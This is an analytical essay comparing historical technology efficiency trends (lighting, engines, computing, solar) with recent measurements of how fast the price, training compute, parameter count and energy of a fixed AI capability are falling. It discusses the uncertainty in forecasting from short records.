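Unlike chess in 1994, which needed only a better program, language models also needed more efficient hardware. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that researchers had many of the essential ideas by the 1960s but lacked efficient enough hardware. It estimates that training a current frontier model on ENIACs would have cost 70 million times today's world economic output.

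## Choosing which past technologies to compare AI with

The energy efficiency of light, steam, radio and computing has improved at rates from 1% to more than 60% a year, so a forecast for AI based on one of them depends mostly on which one is chosen. A few researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of technologies on a common scale, which gives a firmer basis for choosing than the handful of famous cases.

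### Information and energy

Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, compared technologies by what they do. They tracked three functions (storing, transporting and transforming) for both energy and information over a century or more. Each measure divides a useful output by something the designer has to give up for it, such as watt-hours per kilogram or calculations per second per dollar. They fitted exponential curves to the performance of the best device at each date.

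Information technologies improved by 18.9% to 36.8% a year, with cable bandwidth slowest and calculations per second fastest. Energy technologies improved by 2.8% to 13.2%. Over twenty years, 30% a year multiplies performance 190-fold, and 4% a year only about doubles it. (If these rates are exponents, as in Amaya and Magee's wireless study, the top rate of 36.8% is really about 44% with yearly compounding.)

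*The Energy Demand of ICT* (Aebischer and Hilty, 2015) gives rates for energy alone. The energy needed for a given amount of light fell 3.2% a year over 200 years. For Swiss household appliances between 1970 and 2000, the fall ranged from 2.7% a year for electric ovens to 5.9% for freezers. For computing, it was 36% to 39% a year between 1950 and 2010. Koh and Magee's similar figure of 36.8% measures a different quantity. A 36% yearly fall in energy is a 56% yearly rise in efficiency, which matches Koomey's law.

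Both comparisons cover few technologies, because few have long records. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to fill in the rest from patents. They sorted about five million US patents into 1,757 domains by finding where two patent classification systems overlap. Then they computed each patent's centrality, meaning how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. In 30 technologies with measured records, those with more central patents had improved faster. The fitted rule, leaving out a small correction, is

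k = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

where X is the domain's average centrality, between 0 and 1, and performance grows as e^(kt). They applied the rule to all 1,757 domains.

The average k is 19% a year, but a few very fast domains raise it. More than 60% of domains are below 12.5%, and only 201 are above 36.5%, the rate for integrated circuits. Candles are near the bottom at 2.8%. The twenty fastest domains are all software, and the fastest, software for managing networks, has a k of 229%, or a tenfold improvement every year.

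Nobody has measured a tenfold yearly improvement in network software, and it is hard to know what one would mean. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* gives measured rates of 3% to 65% a year across domains, so the software estimates lie far outside the data behind the rule. The rule's estimates are also sensitive to centrality, since an extra 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by 1.9.

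Setting some of the patent estimates beside Koh and Magee's measurements shows where they agree.

| Technology | Measured rate | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing (chips, in the patent data) | 36.8% | 42.6% |
| Information storage (magnetic, in the patent data) | 20.8% | 19.5% |
| Engines | about 5% | 14.0% |
| Electric motors | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Batteries, energy per kilogram | 2.8% | 13.3% |
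| Lighting | 3.6% | 16.6% |

Patent estimates closely match these measures for information technologies, but are three to five times too high for energy technologies. A lighting patent may cover a better reflector or a cooler housing, which improves the product without producing more light per watt. The patent data support the finding that information technologies improve faster than energy technologies, but they shouldn't be used to set the rate in an efficiency forecast.

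### Why the groups differ

The obvious explanation for why computing has improved faster than lamps and engines is that their efficiency is limited. They convert energy from one form to another and can't deliver more than they take in. The best power plants and LEDs have less than a doubling left. A bit has no required size. It has been stored as a hole in a punched card, a magnetised spot on a tape and a small charge in a memory cell, each using less material than the one before. A channel can also carry information with almost no errors, while any real engine wastes some of its heat.

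Theoretical limits explain why energy curves flatten, but not why they were slow to begin with. Newcomen's engine was far below its theoretical limit, yet the best engines improved slowly for the next sixty years. Koh and Magee reject the limit as a direct explanation for similar reasons. They also reject the idea that energy technologies improve slowly because they are older, since information technologies were already improving faster in the nineteenth century.

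Koh and Magee's preferred explanation, which draws on the engineer Daniel Whitney, is modularity. When a system divides into parts that don't disturb one another, separate teams can improve each part at the same time. Circuits that process information use little power, so designers can mostly ignore how one part loads the next. In an engine or a power line, the parts carry large amounts of energy, so any mismatch between them causes losses, heat or vibration, and improving one part forces changes in the others. Modularity also fits the exceptions, because the fastest energy technologies in the study keep energy in electrical form throughout. These include power transmission, which improved 13.2% a year, and capacitors, which gained 14.8% a year in energy stored per kilogram. Koh and Magee concede that they could not rule out other causes, such as stronger demand for information.

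If they are right, computing belongs in the fast group only under some conditions. Chips improved fastest under Dennard scaling. Since it ended, leakage and heat have made the parts of a chip depend on one another much as the parts of an engine do, so an AI chip that draws 1,000 watts is partly an energy technology.

### Do technologies improve fastest when they are new?

A technology's age may matter as well as its type. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological history to inform AI forecasts, argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible and that rapid improvement follows. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a whole day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. The first laser was too dim for its spot to show up in a photograph. Inventors racing to make something work at all ignore everything else, which leaves many easy improvements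 for later.

AI Impacts reports how quickly some past technologies improved. Between 1800 and 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years. The energy per kilogram of conventional explosives rose 20% in the century before 1945. By 1960, nuclear weapons had a thousand times the energy density of the first nuclear weapon.

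The mechanism is plausible for AI because the team that first reaches some level of ability is aiming for that ability, not for efficiency. The same pattern occurred in chess, where Deep Blue searched far more positions than the phone program that later matched it.

The table below tests the claim on the technologies covered so far, plus solar panels. It counts years from each technology's first practical use, except for solar panels and white LEDs, where it counts from the start of the data. Most of the 10-year and 20-year gains come from a fitted rate, not from measurements in those exact years. The nine-year chess figure compares Deep Blue with Deep Fritz, which examined about 8 million positions a second when it beat Kramnik in 2006.

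| Technology and start | What improved | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years | Early rate per year | Later rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | work per unit of fuel | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3% | 1.7% (1777–1910) |
| Filament bulb, 1883 | light per watt | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.6% | – |
| Radio, 1895 | bits per second | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 5.3% | 67% (1979–2009) |
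| Electronic computers, 1946 | computations per kWh | 170-fold | 6,800-fold | 67% | 31% (after 2000) |
| Solar modules, 1956 | capacity per dollar | 6-fold | 40-fold | 20% | 11% (1980–2013) |
| Personal computers, 1975 | computations per kWh | 96-fold | 9,100-fold | 58% | 31% (after 2000) |
| Cellular networks, 1979 | bits per second | 170-fold | 28,000-fold | 67% | – |
| Champion-level chess, 1997 | positions searched per second (fewer is better) | 25-fold (9 years) | 10,000-fold (12 years) | 115% | – |
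| White LEDs, about 2006 | light per watt | 3.2-fold | 5.7-fold (15 years) | 12% | 2% (2022–2026) |

Computers, solar modules and LEDs fit the claim that technologies improve faster at first than later, but steam engines and radio do not. Radio is the clearest counter-example, because it improved slowly for more than eighty years before speeding up around 1979, by Amaya and Magee's estimate.

But a defender of the claim could reply that the cellular network was a new technology that began in 1979, which would make radio one of the best examples of early improvement. The LED could equally be a new technology or the latest stage of electric light. Anyone free to choose the start date can make most histories fit, so the claim is hard to refute and less useful for forecasting than it seems.

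Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, avoided choosing start dates by hand. They re-analysed Koh and Magee's six information curves, five of which begin in the nineteenth century, and found that a constant growth rate fitted none of them. In every case the doubling time had shrunk, so the fastest progress came late. A curve with a single break fitted about as well as one that sped up smoothly, and they could not tell which was right. They also warned that a trend that keeps accelerating must eventually break down. Their data end in 2004, and computing was already slowing. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

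Efficiency gains depend much more on the kind of technology than on its age. In their first ten years, the lamps and the steam engine gained 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold, while computers gained about a hundredfold or more. An AI Impacts post puts the chance that at least one of its patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%. It gives Moore's law, which continued smoothly through several changes of device, as a counter-example to the idea that progress speeds up after a breakthrough.

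### The curves nobody draws

Every technology in the table succeeded. AI Impacts chose its examples from people's suggestions of possible sudden jumps in progress, which favours dramatic cases.

The data behind *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) give a rough idea of what is missing. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 series of technology costs and dropped 13, a fifth of the total, because the evidence that costs were falling was too weak. The 13 include gasoline, cane sugar and electricity from gas-fired combined-cycle plants. Nuclear electricity was also dropped, because it became two or three times more expensive. For decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of three over 150 years and ended about where it started.

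Most of the 53 technologies that did improve did so slowly, with a median cost decline of about 7% a year. Costs fell much faster than 10% a year for only five: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. DNA sequencing, which reads information from molecules, improved fastest, and its cost per unit fell by more than half each year. The other four are computer or optical hardware.

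Even Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost series underrepresent failed technologies, because they chose the series mainly for data availability, and a technology abandoned after five years seldom leaves one. Patent data should be less biased, since inventors also patent technologies that fail. But Singh and colleagues calibrated their patent-based rule on 30 technologies with long measured records, so the calibration may introduce the same bias.

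Progress can also stop after a long run of success. According to AI Impacts, the speed of transatlantic flight doubled twice in less than 40 years. Airliners then stopped getting faster because few passengers would pay for more speed, even though it was physically possible. The Boeing 707 of the late 1950s cruised at about 900 km/h, as its successors do today. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a replacement.

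Koh and Magee found one such case among their 14 measures. Engine power per dollar of purchase price hardly improved for 60 years. They suggest that buyers and regulators had begun to ask for other things, such as fuel economy, less noise and cleaner exhaust, which power per dollar doesn't measure. AI developers could likewise use future efficiency gains for something other than making a fixed capability smaller. A small model would still be possible, but developers might build it later.

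### How far to trust a past rate

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts on the cost curves they collected. From each year in each series, they forecast later costs using only the previous five yearly changes. They then compared the forecasts with the actual costs, which gave them about 6,400 errors at horizons of up to 20 years.

In their model, the logarithm of cost falls by an average amount each year, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price this year, the trend continues from the higher price and does not return to the old line. The variance of the forecast error is then proportional to

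τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The τ term is the build-up of random shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average rate. The τ²/m term comes from having to estimate that rate. A small mistake in the rate grows with every year of the forecast, and a longer record makes the mistake smaller. For a forecast ten years ahead, the expression is 30 with five years of data and 15 with twenty.

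The hindcasts matched this pattern, but their errors were larger than the simple rule predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and allowing for that roughly doubles the variance. Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected version to solar modules, whose costs had fallen about 10% a year. Their central forecast put the 2030 price at about a fifth of the 2013 price, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower than in 2013.

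Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Across the 53 series, the size of the yearly shocks was almost proportional to the rate of improvement. The next table applies this to a technology that improves 40% a year, roughly the rate for leading AI chips. Each entry is the factor by which the outcome would typically miss the forecast in either direction. This is one standard deviation, so the miss would be larger about one time in three.

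| Years of data | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 37 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 7.0 |

At 40% improvement a year, the expected gain after ten years is 29-fold. With five years of data, the typical range is about 4-fold to 200-fold. The top row applies to AI, because records of the cost of delivering a fixed AI capability go back only a few years. A technology that improves faster than 40% a year would have wider ranges.

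These ranges may be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond removed the 13 non-improving technologies after looking at their full records, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They report that leaving data in or out made little difference to their results, but even among the technologies that improved, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. Their data are costs, so they did not test the rule on energy per unit of service.

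Forecasting from total production instead of time doesn't improve accuracy much. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from this law with those from a simple time trend, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

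### Where AI belongs

Published comparisons between AI and older efficiency curves are few and informal. Grace's report on algorithms compared some forms of machine learning with chess, factoring and physics simulation, all of them software. Duraisamy covers a wider range of technologies, with supercomputers as the main example. In 2008 an IBM executive warned that a machine doing 10^18 operations a second might need 2 gigawatts if it used ordinary processors alone. The first machines to reach that speed, which opened from 2022, need around 20 megawatts, about a hundredth as much.

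Duraisamy concludes that people underestimate engineering. But the example is less surprising than it looks, because a hundredfold gain in 14 years is 39% a year, close to the trend for leading supercomputers over the same period. The forecast failed because it assumed that chips would stay the same type as in 2008, and anyone who had extended the efficiency curve would have come close. Duraisamy's other examples are about prices. The price of lithium-ion cells fell from thousands of dollars per kilowatt-hour in the early 1990s to less than $100 in 2024, but the energy they store per kilogram, which a phone depends on, has grown much more slowly.

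Three arguments support putting AI in the fast group. First, it runs on the same kind of hardware that set the fastest measured records. Second, a language model's output is information, so producing it doesn't require a fixed amount of material or energy. Third, different companies can work separately on better chips, better training methods and ways to store parameters in fewer bits, and their gains multiply.

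But computing no longer improves as fast as it once did. The software improvement rates that would rank AI at the very top are estimated from patents that stop in 2015, before large language models existed. Heavy investment in AI is not a strong argument for fast improvement either. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a domain, their proxy for research effort, explains only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates. Another objection is that AI improves like ships or buildings, which grew mainly because people paid for bigger ones. When a reader raised this with AI Impacts, the writer there thought it reasonable but doubted that it would hold, because the most important AI abilities are far more valuable than a building's height. The objection matters less when capability is fixed, since the question is then how small a system with that capability can be.

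A phone running a model combines parts from several groups of technologies, so it is better to give each part its own reference class than to treat AI as a single technology.

| Part of the system | Nearest record | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | energy per litre, 1884–2004 | 3.7% |
| Memory | capacity of AI chips, 2010–2023 | 19% |
| Arithmetic | energy efficiency of AI chips | 26% to 40% |
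| Model design and training | chess software, 2013–2021 | 54% |

Batteries are firmly in the slow group. At 3.7% a year, a battery would hold only about 1.4 times as much energy after a decade, so nearly all of the energy saving must come from chips and models. Chip records go back sixty years, and the post-2000 rates are the sensible ones to use. The comparison for model design is doubtful, because chess is a narrow task and no older technology is a close match. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' figures for small AI models, 2.3-fold a year per watt and 4.2-fold per joule, combine better chips with better models and equal or exceed the fastest of Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost series. For that part of the forecast, past technologies are less useful for supplying a rate than for showing how widely a forecast based on a short, fast record can miss.

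## How fast the cost of a fixed AI capability is falling

AI's efficiency record is only a few years long, and nobody has measured it as consistently as Nordhaus measured lamps. Researchers have tracked four quantities: the price of a fixed level of performance, the computing it takes to train a model to that level, the number of parameters the model needs, and the energy it uses per answer. Their rates of improvement range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year, and much of the spread comes from differences in what each study holds fixed.

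### Price

Price data is the most plentiful because companies publish what they charge per million tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from April 2024 to October 2025, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that compares AI models. It calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the prices of each model's cheapest provider by the number of tokens the model needed. The three benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software).

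A plain plot of cost over time would mix weak, cheap models with strong, expensive ones. Gundlach and colleagues therefore fitted

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(Y / (1 − Y)) + c × t

where Y is the share of questions a model got right and t is time in years. The b term allows for better models costing more, so e^(−c) is the factor by which the cost of a fixed score falls each year. Using ln(Y / (1 − Y)) instead of Y stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

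| Benchmark | Models included | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | best value, all | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | best value, open-weight | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | every open-weight model | 1.2-fold | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| AIME | best value, all | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| AIME | best value, open-weight | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
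| AIME | every open-weight model | 2.7-fold | 1.4 to 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | best value, all | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

"Best value" models are those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. As with lamps, the best available device is the relevant one, and the paper's headline rate of 5- to 10-fold a year comes from these rows. The software row has only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in price.

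Some of the fall in price comes from companies accepting thinner profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues divided the yearly rate of decline in open-weight prices by the yearly gain in computing per dollar. That left a decline of about 3.2-fold a year for GPQA and 3.3-fold for AIME, which they attribute to better models and software.

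Dividing by 1.43 seems to be a small error. It would be right if the cost of computing fell 30% a year, but the cited Epoch AI trend is a 30% yearly rise in computing per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5-fold and 3.6-fold. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval for the GPQA figure, which runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models, the GPQA price fell 1.2-fold a year, so better chips alone could explain the whole fall.

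The rate also depends on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, the price fell 31-fold a year for the top group and 1.7-fold for the bottom group. Epoch AI had earlier found a wider spread, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task and the level. It measured the price per token, which misses the extra tokens that newer models use. Its data began in 2023, so they included the first price cuts, and it had about a tenth as many models per benchmark as Gundlach and colleagues.

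Models had only recently reached the top GPQA scores, so these data can't show whether prices fall fast because a capability level is high or because it is new. If newness is the reason, the price of today's frontier capability will fall quickly at first and then more slowly. Compounding the 31-fold annual rate for three years gives a 30,000-fold fall, which 18 months of data don't support.

Prices also depend on how many users' queries a data centre can answer at the same time on one chip, whereas a phone serves a single user. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 queries together gives 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule of handling one. If hosts got better at this between 2024 and 2025, some of the fall in the price of a fixed score came from an improvement that doesn't help phones.

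### Training computing at the frontier

Phones don't train the models they run, but the cost of training determines who can afford to make a good small model. Measuring that cost over several years is difficult because each benchmark can only distinguish models within a limited range of capability, with weaker models scoring near zero and stronger ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2025) joined about 40 benchmarks into one scale. It assigned a capability number to each of about 200 models, and a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduced the known scores.

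On this scale, record-setting models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimated how much of that improvement came from larger training runs and attributed the rest to better methods. They found that the computation needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls about sixfold each year.

The split between extra computing and better methods depends heavily on how much capability extra computing adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's progress is equivalent to a 27-fold increase in computing, and that developers actually used 4.5 times as much. Better methods then account for 27 / 4.5, or a factor of 6. If each tenfold increase in computing adds a quarter less capability than assumed, the same progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase and methods account for a factor of 18. If it adds a quarter more, they account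 for a factor of 3. The estimate of how much capability computing adds relied on just 12 models from Meta's Llama series. Ho and colleagues also note that benchmarks favor models tuned to them, and that a single number oversimplifies what a model can do.

### Catching up to a known level

The sixfold figure describes how methods improve at the frontier. For small devices, a forecaster might instead ask how quickly the least computation needed to train a model to an already known level falls. To estimate this, one can pick a score, list each model that reached it with less training computation than any earlier one, and fit a line through them.

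For models from 2023 to 2025, this method gives a fall of about 57-fold a year when capability levels with better data get more weight, and 16-fold a year at the median level. It uses Epoch AI's computing estimates and Artificial Analysis's average of ten benchmarks.

Matching an existing AI capability should be faster than reaching it first. The first team to reach a level of capability often uses far more computing than necessary, and its success shows others that the level is reachable. Later teams can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. These advantages would help developers match that capability with a phone-sized model.

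But the annual fall ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across individual levels, which suggests that the method is fragile. One level starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of computing. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates reached the same level with much less, so that week is counted as rapid progress. Dropping Grok 3 and the largest Llama model lowers the weighted figure to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold.

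Two further problems inflate the estimated rate of decline. Later models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the benchmarks. Many are also reasoning models, which score higher by computing for longer on each answer. A given capability therefore appears to need less training compute, but using it takes more energy, which on a phone must come from the battery.

### Objections to the training figures

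*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) argues that several well-known estimates of about threefold improvement a year agree by coincidence, because they measure different things. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, but his arguments can be checked against other evidence.

One objection to an older Epoch AI estimate, in which the computing needed for a fixed performance halved every eight months (a 2.8-fold fall each year), is that some methods help more as training runs grow, so the estimate can count larger runs as better algorithms. Suppose the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was N times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2018 and 10N times at the scale of 2025. A developer who adopted it in 2018 and then changed only the size of the training runs would appear to have improved the algorithms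 tenfold by 2025. Byrnes estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and one correction to how developers balance model size against data.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the same effect with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might cut the compute needed 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and 4-fold in a run of 10^25. Davidson thinks AI companies avoid most of the distortion by measuring progress every few months, at nearly constant scale. The effect still matters for small devices because a phone-sized model takes a smaller training run than a frontier model and may gain less from such methods.

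Byrnes's other main objection is double counting. If a company buys more chips, its software may at first use only 40% of their speed instead of 60%. Engineers who restore the 60% could report a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, although each chip is only doing as much computing as before the purchase. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips counts it twice. Byrnes suspects that this kind of accounting is behind the guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

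An experiment gives some support to the lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public set of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the computing needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Model designs alone improved 24% a year, close to Byrnes's estimate.

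The largest experimental runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of a frontier run, and covered only the first stage of training. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity for useless text. A phone-sized model may therefore keep more of the gain from better data than a frontier model would.

Byrnes accepts the threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model, but attributes it mainly to distillation, in which small models learn from larger ones and improve as those do. If that is right, small models would improve more slowly if frontier progress slowed. But the large models needed to teach small ones today's frontier capabilities already exist.

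### From training computing to running computing

Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's parameters and its computing per token grow roughly with the square root of its training computing. A sixfold yearly fall in training computing would then cut computing per token by √6, or 2.4-fold. The 16-fold and 57-fold catch-up rates become 4-fold and 7.5-fold. These rates are much closer to the 3-fold rate they got from prices, so part of the disagreement between the published figures comes from comparing training with running.

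The rule holds for developers who want to train as cheaply as possible. Those who expect to run a model billions of times train a smaller one for longer. Patel and Han report that frontier models get up to 100 times as much training as the cheapest method would give them. A developer who wants a capable phone model can do the same, so the model could shrink faster than the rule predicts, and its training cost might not fall at all.

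### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

All of these estimates use data from before 2026, and some newer evidence points to faster progress. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5.

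In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data, which cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The speed-up may be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so in early 2026 it may have applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress will slow once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison between older and newer models. Mowshowitz still reads the data as evidence that progress is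 accelerating.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. It barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the models improved greatly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic, makes the same point about loss.

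A curve of loss against release date doesn't show how fast the cost of a fixed capability is falling, because a model can reach a lower loss through better methods or simply through more computing. The curve does suggest that methods may be improving faster than the 2023–2025 estimates imply, and stronger frontier models are also better for training small ones. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. If that happens, every rate from before 2026 could be too low.

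### Parameters

The number of parameters largely determines whether a model fits in a device's memory, so it is the measure closest to the small-device question. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced a quantity called capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same performance / parameters the model has

A model with 2 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 4 billion has a density of 2. For *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), a group at Tsinghua University estimated the density of 29 open base models (models that have been through pretraining only) and fitted an exponential to the highest values over time. In their fit, density doubles about every 3.3 months, or 12-fold a year, which is far faster than chips have ever improved.

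*Densing Law of LLMs* says that nobody can yet measure a model's capability in absolute terms. Its density measure is relative and based on popular benchmarks, which developers of small models have every reason to tune for. The paper nevertheless predicts that the law will hold for "a considerable period". If density kept growing 12-fold a year, in four years a model with fewer than 400,000 parameters would match a current 8-billion-parameter model, so the trend must slow well before then.

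*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether density improves for every kind of ability. It measured how many facts 100 open-weight models could recall, using models released since September 2023, and fitted

accuracy = β₀ + 0.149 × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore recalls about 15 percentage points more. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the paper's figure for reasoning benchmarks, a model of fixed size should gain 0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The observed gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, it corresponds to density rising about 1.3-fold a year.

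Based on these 100 models, newer small models reason much better than older ones of the same size but don't recall noticeably more facts. Distillation and better training text help a model use its parameters better, but each stored fact still seems to take up space. A capability that is mostly reasoning could therefore run on a phone many years before one that depends on recalling obscure facts, unless the phone can look the facts up.

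### Energy

Saad-Falcon and colleagues define intelligence per watt as mean accuracy divided by mean power draw, and they split its 5.3-fold rise between 2023 and 2025 into 3.1-fold from models and 1.7-fold from chips. The measure leaves out time. If two computers both draw 50 watts and answer 70% of queries correctly, they have the same intelligence per watt, even if one takes 2 seconds per query and the other takes 20. The energy per correct answer is

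energy per correct answer = power × time / accuracy

or 143 joules for the fast computer and 1,429 for the slow one. On a battery, the slow one would run out ten times sooner.

Accuracy per joule does include time, and its 18-fold rise splits into the same 3.1-fold from models and 5.9-fold from chips. (The caption of one chart gives the period as 16 months, which would make the rate 8.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.)

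The chip part of both figures needs correcting, because the chips were not all new in the years they represent.

| Year | Model | Chip | Queries answered well | Implied average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W |

The last column is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt. The Quadro card's data sheet dates from March 2019, and Nvidia had published the data sheet for its successor, the RTX 6000 Ada, by February 2023. Apple's chip came out in late 2024. The 5.9-fold gain from chips therefore took about five and a half years, not two. That is 38% a year, which is consistent with the general trend for AI chips. Models added a 3.1-fold gain over two years, or 1.8-fold a year. Together, these gains improved accuracy per joule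 about 2.4-fold a year.

Even that may slightly favor Apple, because the researchers recorded only the graphics processor's power for its chip, while Nvidia's sensors report power for the whole card, including its memory. The power readings also have an error of 10% to 15%. The 2025 model takes about 60 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so the trend applies to an expensive desktop computer, not a phone.

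Google has published the closest thing to an energy series for a real service. In August 2025 it reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh, about as much as nine seconds of watching television, after a 33-fold drop in twelve months. The 0.24 Wh covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle spare machines, and cooling and power losses. The AI chips account for a little over half of it, and counting only chips in active use would give 0.10 Wh.

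That figure doesn't hold capability fixed, since Google changed the models behind the app during the year. It is also a median, so if half of all requests are short, it stays low however much energy the longest ones use. Much of the saving probably came from sending prompts to smaller models and keeping machines busier, and only the smaller models help a phone.

Ostrovsky's newer estimate of 0.6 Wh for a short chatbot reply is more than twice Google's figure, but the two cover different services and use different methods, so the difference isn't evidence that energy use has risen.

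### More tokens per task

The rates so far measure how fast the cost of a fixed result falls. Users' bills have not fallen as fast, because newer models write far more tokens per task. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running GPQA Diamond on then-current models rose, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell sharply. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly level, but some models now cost thousands of dollars to test on it.

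Reasoning models are the main cause, because their long intermediate steps can make an answer expensive even when the price per token is low. Agents multiply this expense because they process their instructions and earlier results again at each step of a task.

A newer model can cost more to run even when it is smaller. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the computing to train and scored higher in its reasoning mode. But it cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer.

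With reasoning, a model small enough to fit in a small device's memory can reach a level that once took a much larger one, but it uses more energy and time. At 10 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 50 seconds, while an answer that first needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 17 minutes. The long DeepSeek-R1 query uses almost fifty times as much energy as a short chatbot reply. If energy per correct answer improves 2.4-fold a year, that difference offsets about four and a half years of progress.

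Demand for tokens has grown faster than any of the efficiency rates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite a 1,300-fold increase in the tokens Google Cloud processed each month, although this reflects both more users and more tokens per user.

### The rates compared

These rates overlap, so multiplying them would count the same progress several times. Price and energy per answer, for example, both already reflect better chips and smaller models. For a small device, the parameter rows are relevant to memory and the energy rows to battery use. The price rows apply to people who use AI through a data centre.

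| Measure | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
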